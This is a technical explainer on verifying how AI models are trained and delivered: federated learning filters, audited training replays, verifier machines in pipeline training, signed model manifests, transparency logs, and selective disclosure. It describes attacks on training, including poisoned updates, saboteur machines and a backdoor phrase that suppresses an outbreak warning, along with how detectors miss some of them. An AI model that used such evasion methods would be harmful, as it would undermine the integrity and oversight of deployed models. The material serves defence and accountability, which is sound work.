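If the company only adds up the updates, this proof is easy. Each agency publishes a Pedersen commitment to its update *m*:

*c* = *m*·*G* + *o*·*H*

Here *G* and *H* are public elements of a mathematical group, and *o* is a secret random number. Adding the three commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates. The company announces that sum and the sum of the random numbers, and anyone can check that both match the combined commitment.

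Rejecting suspicious updates is harder to prove because it involves comparisons and sometimes sorting. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that suits zero-knowledge proofs. The coordinator scales every update to length 1, adds them up, and measures how closely each one's direction matches the total's. Suppose the scaled updates are (0.6, 0.8) from A, (0.8, 0.6) from B and (−1, 0) from C. The total is (0.4, 1.4), and the scores are 0.93, 0.80 and −0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the coordinator leaves out C.

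The coordinator then proves that it calculated the scores, applied the threshold and combined the remaining updates correctly. The proof doesn't reveal which updates the coordinator rejected, or how many, because an attacker could use that information to craft updates that barely pass. In tests with several attacks, the method lowered the model's accuracy by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check.

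In the outbreak project, the filter could reject an honest update from the first region with a new disease, because that region's unusual records might make its update point away from the others. An attacker whose update stays close to the majority would pass. The agencies also have to trust the company with their individual updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues left that privacy problem for later work because solving it together with filtering and proof was too much for one paper.

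### Replaying training steps that nobody may see

OPFL, published in September 2026, checks how a participant produced its update. It uses replay with a calibrated tolerance, much like OVIG, but the checkers never see the data.

In secure multiparty computation, several computers calculate with secret shares and learn only the agreed result. Secret shares are pieces of a number that reveal nothing individually. For example, 7 can be split into 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. The computers can add numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, which makes training much slower.

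OPFL works in five steps:

1. Each participant pays a deposit and publishes a Merkle root of its training inputs.
2. In every round, it trains on its own GPU, publishes a commitment to the gradient, and sends secret shares of the gradient to a committee.
3. The committee checks that the shares match the commitment.
4. It picks some participants and rounds at random. Those participants also send shares of the training inputs for that round.
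5. The committee repeats the training step on the shares and compares the two gradients.

The gradients never match exactly, because a GPU and a secure computation round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured the differences in honest runs and set limits at 21 points along the sorted list of differences and on the largest difference. They needed 100 honest steps to set these limits reliably. With only 20, the check wrongly rejected 32.4% of honest BERT steps when the texts were twice as long as those used to set the limits.

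They then tried four simple attacks: reusing old gradients, reversing them, multiplying them by 5 or 10, and training on false labels. The committee caught every attack and rejected no honest steps. As the table above shows, it also stopped the attacker who knew the limits.

But the researchers audited every step in these tests, and OPFL's overhead is low only when the committee audits a few. At an audit rate of 1%, the committee has a 63% chance of catching a participant that skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds, but only a 1% chance of catching one that cheats once. An audit rate of 5% raises the first figure to 99.4%. As in OVIG, the deposit mainly deters participants that want to save work.

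The cost estimates are for five participants training a LeNet with 61,700 weights for 1,000 rounds.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs with ZKSL, the fastest version | 12,190 s |
| Secure computation of every step | 1,920 s |
| OPFL, 10% of steps audited | 192 s |
| OPFL, 1% of steps audited | 19.5 s |

The ZKSL figure is extrapolated from another team's hardware. The times also leave out communication and commitments, although sending messages between the computers is often the slowest part of secure computation. The network is tiny, so the times are weak evidence of how long auditing a language model would take.

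OPFL assumes that most committee members are honest, and the tested version also assumes that they follow the protocol. If too many members pool their shares, they can reconstruct patient records, so the agencies would need to choose members who are unlikely to collude. The check for false labels works only if an agency committed to the correct labels at the start. An agency that commits to false labels and then trains on them as the protocol requires will pass every audit. OPFL also relies on a separate system to add up the approved updates privately.

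### Layers spread across untrusted machines

In ordinary federated learning, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline training avoids this by giving each machine a group of layers, called a stage. Machines send their outputs, called activations, to the next stage in the forward pass and send gradients to the previous stage in the backward pass. Many copies of the pipeline can run at once on different data. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

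The checks described so far compare or combine complete updates, so they don't cover the messages between stages. A false activation also affects every later stage, which can make honest machines look dishonest. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, places trusted verifier machines between the stages to monitor the messages.

Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and another of the gradients. With the usual setting for activations, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current values from all machines at that stage. If the old average is 10 and the current values average 12, the new average is 10.2. The verifier uses four measures of how far each machine's message is from the running average. It flags the machine for a violation if any of the four is outside the normal range, and normally bans it after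 five violations. The verifier removes one violation from a machine's count after 100 clean steps in a row, so an honest machine can recover from an occasional odd result.

When a verifier flags a machine, it notifies the verifiers at later stages so that they don't flag the machines there for the same error. It also replaces the affected gradients with the stored average so that training can continue.

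In the main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 600 million weights on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. A lower loss means a better model.

| Attack | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.821 | 3.819 | – |
| Sending zeros as activations | 11.761 | 3.809 | 100% |
| Sending activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 3.841 | 100% |
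| Adding subtle noise to gradients | 4.176 | 3.943 | 79% |
| Flipping the sign of 10% of gradient values | 3.994 | 3.982 | 0% |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, but missed some weaker ones that still made the model worse. The results were less consistent with larger models. In a test with 4 billion weights and 176 machines, it caught 69% of attackers, and the final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. With 1.2 billion weights, it caught every machine that sent old activations, but five of every eight machines it banned were honest.

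These tests covered attempts to disrupt training. A backdoor can leave the average loss almost unchanged, and the researchers say SENTINEL doesn't address backdoors. SENTINEL therefore suits volunteers worried about saboteurs better than an emergency agency worried about hidden behaviour.

The model's owner also has to control part of the system. In an example with 40 stages and eight copies of the pipeline, the owner runs one complete copy, or 40 of the 320 machines (12.5%). It needs these at the start of training, when only honest machines may take part so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like. The owner also runs the verifiers, which are much cheaper than the training machines.

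The owner may have to run a larger share of the machines, because the design assumes that every machine holding the first or last layers is honest. If the owner ran all of those as well, it would need 54 of the 320 machines, or about 17%. The design also requires that fewer than half of the machines at any stage are malicious. The alternative, having a second machine repeat every calculation, caught all attackers but halved the training speed.

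The verifiers create a further privacy risk for the health agencies, because activations and gradients can reveal information about the records used to compute them. Each agency could run the first layers itself to keep its raw records in-house, but it would still have to trust whoever runs the verifiers.

### Checking that the owner authorised each record

An organisation may prefer to lend its data to a single trainer. It then needs to know that the trainer used only permitted records. A proof of training doesn't show this, because it is valid for any dataset the trainer commits to.

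*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adds the missing check on where training data came from. In its example, a bank licenses customer records to a financial technology company and later suspects that the company also trained on stolen records. Showing the records to an auditor could violate European data protection law.

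The protocol has four steps:

1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its set of records.
2. The trainer publishes commitments to its own dataset, then trains the model.
3. The trainer proves each training step with sumcheck.
4. For each record in the trainer's dataset, the bank proves to the auditor whether it belongs to the bank's set.

The bank uses a zero-knowledge set, a tree of commitments that Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced in 2003. With it, the bank can prove that a record is or isn't in the set without revealing anything else about the set.

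The meaning of a match depends on what the bank put in the set. If the set contains only licensed records, every training record should match, and any that doesn't is unauthorised. If it contains records the bank never licensed, a match is evidence of misuse. Sharma uses both readings, so a contract would have to state which one applies.

The difference matters because the check finds only exact matches. If a trainer changed the income in a stolen customer record by one dollar, the record would no longer match the bank's set, and a search for stolen records would miss it. But when every record has to match a licensed one, an altered record fails the check. The protocol is therefore much better at enforcing a list of permitted records than at finding theft.

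The protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, and the largest test of the training proof had only 256 records with 23 features each. Each training step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and its proof was about 80 kilobytes. Checking whether a record belonged to the set added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. In a test with 4,096 training records, the auditor correctly identified every record from the bank, but Sharma didn't test forged proofs.

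Sharma estimates that 100 training steps on 30,000 records would take about 10 hours to prove. At 20 kilobytes per record, the membership proofs would add up to about 600 megabytes. An auditor could manage both for a simple credit-scoring model.

More seriously, a dishonest trainer could use different data for the two checks. The training proof processes the dataset column by column and the membership check processes it row by row, each with its own commitment. The protocol doesn't check that both commitments are to the same dataset, so the trainer could train on stolen records and show the auditor commitments to licensed ones. Sharma suggests an extra proof that the two commitments agree at a random point, but hasn't implemented it.

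The commitments could also leak data, because they don't include the random string that would stop someone from testing guesses. Medical records made up mostly of yes-or-no answers are particularly at risk.

### Starting a run only when everyone has signed

The methods above are meant to detect cheating during or after training. The participants may also want to prevent a run that they haven't all approved. Ansari describes several proposals under which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed, just as two people must authorise a nuclear launch. One version would require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments.

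The three agencies and the company could sign the first hash of the training record, which fixes the specification, the data and the initial weights. Any change to these would require new signatures. But the signatures can't stop the company from running a different job unless the chips can't run without them. Ansari rates the idea speculative and reports that no prototype exists.

One unsolved problem is what to do when a signer doesn't respond. Suppose each party is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that requires every party to sign would work 97% of the time with three parties. With 20 parties, it would work only 82% of the time, and any party could block a run by staying silent.

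Accepting two signatures out of three would raise the figure to 99.97%, but the other two could then outvote the agency whose patients face the greatest risk. Treating silence as approval after a deadline would give an attacker a reason to cut off an agency that might object. For an urgent run, such as retraining the warning model during an outbreak, waiting for a missing signature could also lead to deaths. The parties could name deputies to sign for absent members, but each deputy would hold another key that an attacker could steal.

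## Making a statement about a model undeniable

The evidence described so far mostly covers what happened to the data and the weights, not who vouched for the result. The outbreak company could deliver a model with a flawless proof of training and still claim a year later that it never sent that file. Non-repudiation, the evidence that would defeat such a denial in court, starts with a digital signature. Signing takes a fraction of a second once a computer has hashed the files, but most of the difficulty lies in looking after keys, keeping records and wording contracts.

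### Why a shared key convinces nobody else

The company and the emergency agency could protect a delivery with a message authentication code. They agree on a secret key, and the company combines it with the file to compute a short code. In simplified form,

code = H( key ‖ file )

The agency repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the agency knows that the company sent the file and that nobody changed it on the way, because only the two of them have the key and the agency knows it didn't make the code itself.

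An authentication code is enough if the agency only wants to reassure itself that a file is authentic. A judge can't rely on the code, because the agency could have computed a valid one for any file, including a file it had damaged. A digital signature solves this problem because the agency can check it but can't produce one.

### Proof of origin and proof of receipt

The company's signature is proof of origin, which the agency needs if the model turns out to be faulty. The signature doesn't show that the agency received anything, so the agency also has to sign a receipt containing the hash of what arrived. The company needs this proof of receipt if the agency ignores a corrected version and later claims that it never arrived.

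Neither the company nor the agency wants to go first. If the agency signs a receipt before it has the model, the company may never send the model. If the company sends the model first, the agency can use it and refuse to sign. Splitting the exchange into smaller pieces doesn't help, because one side always gets the last piece it needs before the other does.

A third party that both sides trust can break the deadlock:

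1. The company encrypts the model, signs the hash of the encrypted file and sends both to the agency.
2. The agency, which can't read the file yet, returns a signed receipt for it.
3. The company gives the decryption key to the third party, which publishes the key with a signed date.

The agency's receipt counts as proof of delivery only together with the published key, so the company gains nothing by withholding it. If the key unlocks the wrong model, the signature on the encrypted file is evidence against the company. The third party handles only a short key and never needs to see the weights. Many buyers can use something simpler, such as a contract under which the agency gets no further updates until it signs for the last one.

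### From a folder of files to a signed release

A model usually arrives as a folder with several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. If a company signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from March with the configuration from June, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign a manifest instead, which lists the name and hash of every file. In Red Hat's example, someone signs a language model from IBM and then deletes its configuration file, and the next check fails although the weights haven't changed.

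A public key is only a number, so the agency needs evidence that it belongs to the company. Usually a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs a certificate linking the key to the company. The company could also print the hash of its public key in the contract.

The signature also needs a trustworthy date, because a signer can set its own clock to any time. A timestamping service can sign the manifest's hash together with the current time without seeing the model.

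Next, the company enters the signed manifest in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection. The operator returns a signed receipt with a short Merkle path showing that the entry is in the log.

Since several customers may get the same release, the company should also sign a delivery note that names the agency, the date and the manifest's hash. Otherwise it could admit to signing the files but deny sending them to the agency.

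When the model arrives, the agency hashes the files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signatures, the certificate and the log's receipt. It then signs its own receipt and adds it to the log. The wording should make clear that the agency is confirming delivery, not approving the model. The agency should also store an untouched copy of the folder, because the hashes of the weights will no longer match the manifest once it has adjusted them.

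### The tools available in late 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signed manifests in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format works for models of any size and can also cover datasets. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it.

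Signers can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need to store a long-lived key. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. A certificate authority called Fulcio then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the engineer's account and expires within minutes. The engineer signs the manifest, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. The person checking a model has to state which account and identity provider they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. If the agency accepted any valid Sigstore signature, a stranger could sign an altered model with their own account and it would pass the check.

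The manifest inside the signature file follows a format called in-toto, which developers use for signed records of the steps in making software. An in-toto statement contains a list of files with their hashes and a claim about them. The claim can be that the files make up a model, that someone built them in a certain way, or that they contain certain components.

Separate statements about the same model don't automatically refer to one another. On Sigstore's GitHub page, the user ralphbean asked whether the model signature should include hashes of the other records. Without those hashes, a company could later present the same signed weights with a more flattering account of how they were trained.

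For now, an OpenSSF signature shows who released a model but not how they trained it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for the sources of the training data and the hardware. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* also describes signed records of a model's origin as a feature for future releases.

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a general standard for transparency logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registering a statement with having a document notarised. The log operator checks the signature, applies its published rules for accepting statements, adds the entry and issues a receipt that anyone can check offline.

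The examples come from ordinary software, but the log accepts any kind of statement, including in-toto records. If a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the company can register its hash instead. Even then, the timing of entries may reveal when the company built and released new versions.

A companion draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), defines how programs communicate with such a log. As of August 2026, the IETF had approved the draft but not yet published it as a standard.

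A SCITT log must show everyone the same sequence of entries, so its operator can't give the company one history and the agency another. But the company decides what to submit and might leave out embarrassing statements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise recipients to reject any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. The order of entries doesn't prove the order in which the company signed the statements, since it could sign a statement in March and register it in May.

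### When the training platform signs

In the procedure above, the company writes the manifest and can put anything in it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) instead has the platform that runs the training write it. The prototype produces an AI bill of materials, a signed list of what went into a training run and what came out.

The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but can't run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model with a fixed program, hashes the inputs, the finished model, the performance figures and the logs, and records the software environment. It then signs an in-toto record and the bill of materials. A developer who changes the model or dataset afterwards can't make the hashes match.

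Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, regardless of how long the training lasted. That added about 3% to a 13-second run and less than 0.2% to a run of almost four minutes. The tests used small models on one computer with a consumer GPU. Hashing takes longer for bigger files. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing the 810-gigabyte snapshot of a 405-billion-weight model would take about seven minutes, which is still very little compared with the training time.

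The restrictions on developers are a bigger obstacle. The platform supports only classification and regression, on tables and images, with Google's TensorFlow software. Vandendriessche and colleagues ruled out custom code because a program running on the training machine could falsify the record. Model files are also a risk, since some formats can contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. The prototype blocks the known ways of running such code, but the researchers warn that an attacker might find another.

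The platform signs every record with the same key, so anyone who steals that key can sign a record for any model. The platform also can't detect poisoned data in correctly formatted files. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and leave connecting it to Sigstore's public log for later.

The platform's signature is most useful if its operator has no stake in the result. The outbreak company's cloud provider, for example, shouldn't certify its own work. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. The design also allows for adding a report signed by a chip, which would reduce the need to trust the operator.

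### What the US government requires

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their security measures. Its control AU-10 calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, took certain actions. Each agency decides which actions to cover. They can include writing, sending, receiving and approving information, so the control can require proof of receipt as well as proof of origin.

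Four optional enhancements make the control stricter.

| Enhancement | What it requires | How the emergency agency could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Association of identities | Tie the producer's identity to the information | Require the company's signature and certificate |
| Validation of the producer | Check that link at set intervals | Check the signature again before each installation |
| Chain of custody | Keep the identity of whoever reviewed or released the information | Record who approved the model for use |
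| Validation of the reviewer | Check the reviewer's identity before information moves between security domains | Block a model at the network boundary if the approval isn't valid |

NIST describes a chain of custody as a record of each person who handled the evidence, with the date and purpose of each transfer. "Irrefutable" is too strong a word, because a company can always argue that someone stole its key.

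In a related control, AU-16, NIST notes that when a request passes between organisations, the first system often records who made it, while later systems record only that it came from an authorised person. If the emergency agency's log shows just "authorised user at the company", only the company can find out who sent the model. Under an enhancement to AU-16, organisations therefore preserve individual identities in audit records that span more than one organisation.

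UpGuard's *AU-10*, a security vendor's guide, lists the control only in the high baseline, the standard set of measures for systems whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. A model that directs emergency staff may well qualify, but many other government models won't.

NIST is writing versions of the catalogue for AI systems, called overlays, but they may not close this gap. In January 2026 it issued an outline for predictive AI, the category that would include the outbreak model. The outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an agency has applied the moderate baseline, which leaves out AU-10, and doesn't propose adding it. It does propose controls on integrity, provenance, the authenticity of components, and accountability, and NIST says the list is incomplete.

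NIST planned to publish the first full drafts for comment by the end of June. By October 2026, it had retitled the project's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the page still offered only an earlier concept paper and the January outline. An agency that wants evidence for a future dispute should therefore select AU-10 itself and write the requirement into its contracts.

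### Proofs that convince only the person who asked

Some zero-knowledge proofs convince only the verifier who took part, which limits their use as evidence in court. In the example with the red and green balls, the colour-blind friend knows each time whether he swapped them, so he could by himself write down 20 rounds of questions and correct answers. A stranger reading his notes can't tell whether a person who sees colours ever took part.

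The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose a prover wants to show that it knows a secret number *x*, here 7, without revealing it. The arithmetic wraps round at 23, so 2⁷ = 128 becomes 13. This value, *y*, is public.

1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends *t* = 2⁵ = 32, which becomes 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The prover replies with *s* = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 26 becomes 4.

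The verifier checks that 2ˢ = *t* × *y*ᶜ. The left side is 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ becomes 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 becomes 16.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can write an equally valid transcript by working backwards. They choose *c* = 3 and *s* = 6 first, then solve the equation for *t*, which gives 13. The check succeeds because 2⁶ = 64 and 13 × 12 = 156 both become 18. The transcript is therefore no evidence that the prover took part. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent on elliptic curves, so that nobody can find *x* by trial and error.

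If the prover instead computes the challenge by hashing *t* and the public values, as in zkLoRA, a forger can no longer work backwards from the challenge, because computing it requires *t*. Such a proof, called non-interactive, can convince anyone.

If the prover also includes a message in the hash, the result is a digital signature on that message, known as a Schnorr signature. The signature is therefore a non-interactive proof that the signer knows a private key. A non-interactive proof of training instead shows that someone knew data and weights that fit the published commitments. It doesn't involve the company's private key, so anyone who copies the proof can present it as their own. To take responsibility for the proof, the company has to sign it together with the commitments.

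Some systems, including ZKBoost, use interactive proofs. The emergency agency can still get evidence to show others if the company signs and timestamps each message and each challenge comes from a public source of random numbers published after that message. The company may object because it might want to convince the agency without giving it evidence to pass on to a rival. But the company can't rely on a transcript being worthless to others, because in the example above, an agency that secretly used a hash of *t* as its challenge would have a transcript that nobody could easily have forged.

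Courts will also find signatures easier to handle. Balan and colleagues point out that NIST and other bodies have standardised digital signatures, while zero-knowledge proofs have no widely adopted standard. A judge would probably need experts to explain what a particular proof system guarantees and whether its checking program is sound.

### A backdoor found six months later

Suppose the company delivers version 2.3 of its model on 2 March. On 2 September, the emergency agency finds that a certain phrase in an admission note suppresses the outbreak warning. The company replies that it never sent that version and that the agency's own staff must have tampered with the model.

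The agency starts with the untouched copy it stored in March. It hashes the files and compares the hashes with the manifest. If they match, the agency didn't alter the files after the company signed. It then runs the stored model on a note containing the phrase. If this model also suppresses the warning, the backdoor was there on delivery. If only the version in daily use suppresses it, the agency's later adjustments are the more likely cause, although an attacker could design a backdoor that appears only after further training.

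The other records answer different parts of the dispute.

| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company's signature on the manifest | The company's key signed these exact files | Who used the key |
| Log entry from 2 March | The signature existed by that date | Whether the company sent the files to this agency |
| Company's signed delivery note | The company's key confirmed sending this version to the agency | Whether the files arrived |
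| Agency's signed receipt | The agency acknowledged this version | Whether it installed it |
| Agency's installation records | Which version was running and who installed it, if nobody altered the records | Who created the backdoor |
| Complete proof of training | The declared algorithm and data produced these weights | Whether the data was poisoned |
| Health agency's signature on the dataset | The health agency vouched for these records | Who poisoned them, if anyone did |

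The agency's receipt mainly protects the company, for instance if the agency claims that it never got a later correction. It does little to prove the agency's own case, because the agency could have signed a receipt for any file. To show that the company sent version 2.3, the agency needs the company's signature on the delivery note. Without that signature, the company could say that it made version 2.3 for another customer and sent the agency version 2.2.

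If the signatures and hashes match, the company can't plausibly deny sending the model, but the agency still doesn't know who planted the backdoor. It could have been an engineer at the company, the cloud provider or someone who altered the patient records. If the agency's contract makes the company liable for defects in any model it signs, the agency doesn't need to find out. The company can then use its own records to seek compensation from whoever was responsible.

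### Stolen keys, missing authority and false statements

The company may now argue that a thief signed version 2.3. Suppose it revokes its key on 10 September and says the key was stolen on 1 February. The log shows that the signature existed on 2 March, after the alleged theft but before the company reported it. If the parties go by the alleged date of the theft, the signature is invalid, and the company can escape responsibility by claiming an early date. If they go by the date of the report, the signature remains valid even if the company is telling the truth.

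A contract should settle in advance who is responsible for signatures if the company's key is stolen. It could make the company responsible for every signature dated before it reports the theft, since only the company can protect its key. The SCITT standard doesn't define a revocation policy, so the parties can't rely on it for an answer.

A public log also makes key theft easier to notice. The company can check it every day for signatures it didn't make, and if it ignores one for six months, a judge may wonder why. According to *Model Signing*, the description of OpenSSF's software, signers can use keys kept in a separate security device. Such a device can sign without releasing the key, though an intruder who controls the company's computers might still get it to sign a file. With Sigstore, there is no long-lived signing key to steal, but someone who takes over an engineer's account can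 sign in the engineer's name.

Thieves can also steal the log's key. Birkholz and colleagues say an operator can respond by rolling the log back to a point before the theft and continuing with a new key. Legitimate entries made after that point could lose their place in the log. The company and agency can reduce this risk by registering the same statement in two independent logs, which the standard allows.

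A genuine key may belong to someone who had no right to make the promise. A junior engineer's certificate can show who they are without showing that they are authorised to approve a release for emergency use. The contract should list the people or roles whose signatures bind the company, and perhaps require two signatures. Automated systems also need separate identities. NIST's January outline suggests giving training pipelines identities not shared with other services. If ten programs use one account, a signature from that account won't show which of them released the model.

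An authorised signer can still make a false statement, such as claiming that the company used no records from a certain hospital when it did. Registration shows only who made the claim. If the company later registers a correction, the original stays in the log, so an investigator can see what the company said and when it changed its account. This record may deter a company from lying if it expects someone to check, but it doesn't help an agency that has no other source of information about the training data.

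### Signatures that outlive their algorithms

An agency may use a model for many years, and the certificate used to sign it can expire in that time. Some software then rejects the signature even though nobody has changed the files. A trusted timestamp solves this by showing that the company signed while the certificate was valid.

A broken algorithm is more serious. If a quantum computer in 2036 can forge the kind of signature the company used in 2026, anyone could sign in the company's name, and the company could dismiss its genuine signature as a forgery. To prevent this, the agency should renew the evidence while the old algorithm is still secure. It gathers the model files, manifest, signatures, certificates and log receipts, hashes them with a current hash function, and has a timestamping service sign the result with a newer algorithm. This shows that the original signature existed before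 anyone could forge it. The agency has to include the model files themselves because a broken hash function might let someone create a different model that matches the old manifest.

Log receipts need similar care. In the draft on communicating with SCITT logs, Birkholz and colleagues say operators should keep retired public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check an old receipt. If an operator retires a key because its algorithm is no longer secure, the agency can ask for a new receipt for the same entry, signed with a current key. The agency should do this promptly and keep its own copies, since the company running the log may close before the agency stops using the model.

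## Revealing some facts about a model and hiding the rest

A company may be willing to sign a full record of how it trained a model but not to show all of it to every customer. It can't black out the secret parts, because deleting even one word changes the document's hash, and the signature no longer matches. If the company copies out only the lines a customer needs, nobody can check that they came from the signed record.

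*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins et al., 2023) calls this the bundling problem and gives the example of a driver's licence. A bar only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing, so the customer also has to show details such as height and eye colour.

Selective disclosure solves the problem by changing what the company signs. Suppose the outbreak company prepares this record:

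| Number | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data sources | Names of 14 hospital groups |
| 2 | Training settings | Learning rate, batch size and so on |
| 3 | Training computation | 38 × 10²⁴ operations, including the language model it started from |
| 4 | Passed a security review | No |
| 5 | Test score | Detected 91% of past outbreaks |
| 6 | Known flaws | Misses most outbreaks in small towns |
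| 7 | Cloud provider | Name and location |
| 8 | Licence terms | Payments to data suppliers |

The emergency agency will see fields 3 and 5. Every copy also shows the company's name, the date and the hash of the weights, so the agency can match the record to the model it received.

### A separate hash for each field

The simplest method replaces each field with a hash. The IETF published a standard for this, SD-JWT, in November 2025. As Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, describe it, the procedure would work like this for the outbreak company:

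1. For each field, the company generates a random string, called a salt, and hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together.
2. It shuffles the eight hashes, adds the facts that everyone may see, and signs the result.
3. It sends the agency this signed list, together with the salt, name and value of fields 3 and 5.
4. The agency checks the signature, hashes each of the two fields with its salt, and looks for the results in the list.

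If the company changed the test score from 91% to 95%, the new hash wouldn't be in the list.

Without salts, the agency could also work out field 4 by hashing "passed a security review: yes" and "passed a security review: no" and checking which hash was in the list. With a salt of 128 random bits, the recommended minimum, it would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each answer. Each field needs its own salt, because otherwise the agency could use the salt it receives with the test score to work out the security review result.

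*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed training records that store the type of AI chip and the software versions only as hashes. If those hashes had no salts, someone could quickly identify the chip by trying every one on the market.

SD-JWT hides the names of the withheld fields as well as their values. The agency can still count the hashes, though the company can add decoys to disguise the number of fields. Two agencies that compare their copies can also tell that both copies come from the same record, because the signature and hashes are identical.

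### Opening one branch of a Merkle tree

An SD-JWT contains a hash for every field, even when the company reveals only one. That is fine for eight fields, but the hashes for a million training records would take 32 megabytes. With a Merkle tree, the company signs only the root.

Let *h*₁ to *h*₈ be the salted hashes of the eight fields, and let *h*₁₂ be the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and so on. To open field 3, the company sends its value and salt with three other hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The agency then computes

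*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄),  *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄),  root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the signed root. Opening field 5 as well brings the total to four hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂, *h*₆ and *h*₇₈, because the agency can work out the rest from the two open fields.

The agency receives the hash of the security review, *h*₄, so a Merkle tree needs salts as much as a plain list does. The path also shows the position of each opened field. If all companies use the same layout, the agency knows that the sixth field lists the known flaws and that the company has withheld it.

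*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes using Merkle trees to record a model's training data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes them for model transparency more broadly. Sharif's document is one company's draft, and the IETF hasn't adopted it as a standard.

### Signatures that look different each time

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, let the company reveal chosen fields without showing the signature itself. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, give the current version of the method. The signer turns the fields into numbers *m*₁ to *m*₈ and combines them much as in a Pedersen commitment. In simplified form,

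*B* = *P* + *m*₁·*H*₁ + … + *m*₈·*H*₈,  *A* = *B* / (*x* + *e*)

Here *P* and *H*₁ to *H*₈ are public elements of a group, *x* is the signer's private key and *e* is a random number. The signature consists of *A* and *e* and takes 80 bytes, however many fields there are.

To show fields 3 and 5, the company multiplies *A* and *B* by fresh random numbers, which makes them unrecognisable. It reveals *m*₃ and *m*₅, then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a valid signature and the other six numbers. For this record the proof takes 464 bytes. A second agency would receive a proof that looks completely different, so the two agencies couldn't tell from the proofs that they had seen the same record.

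This protects a person who shows a licence in two bars better than it protects a company that sells one model to two agencies, because the agencies can compare the hash of the weights, which is visible on both copies. An agency may also want to link disclosures, for example to check that a field it requests next year comes from the same record. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, propose an extension that lets a verifier recognise repeat disclosures.

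### Proving that a hidden number is below a limit

The agency may not need the exact amount of computation. If a rule applies to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the company only has to prove that its figure is lower.

In units of 10²⁴ operations, the company's figure is 38 and the highest permitted value is 99. The company commits to 38 and to the difference, 99 − 38 = 61. It then proves that each number fits in seven binary digits, using the same check on binary digits as for updates in federated training. In binary, 38 is 0100110 and 61 is 0111101. If the true figure were 130, the difference would be −31. In the finite field this becomes *p* − 31, which needs far more than seven digits. The agency learns only that the figure is at most 99.

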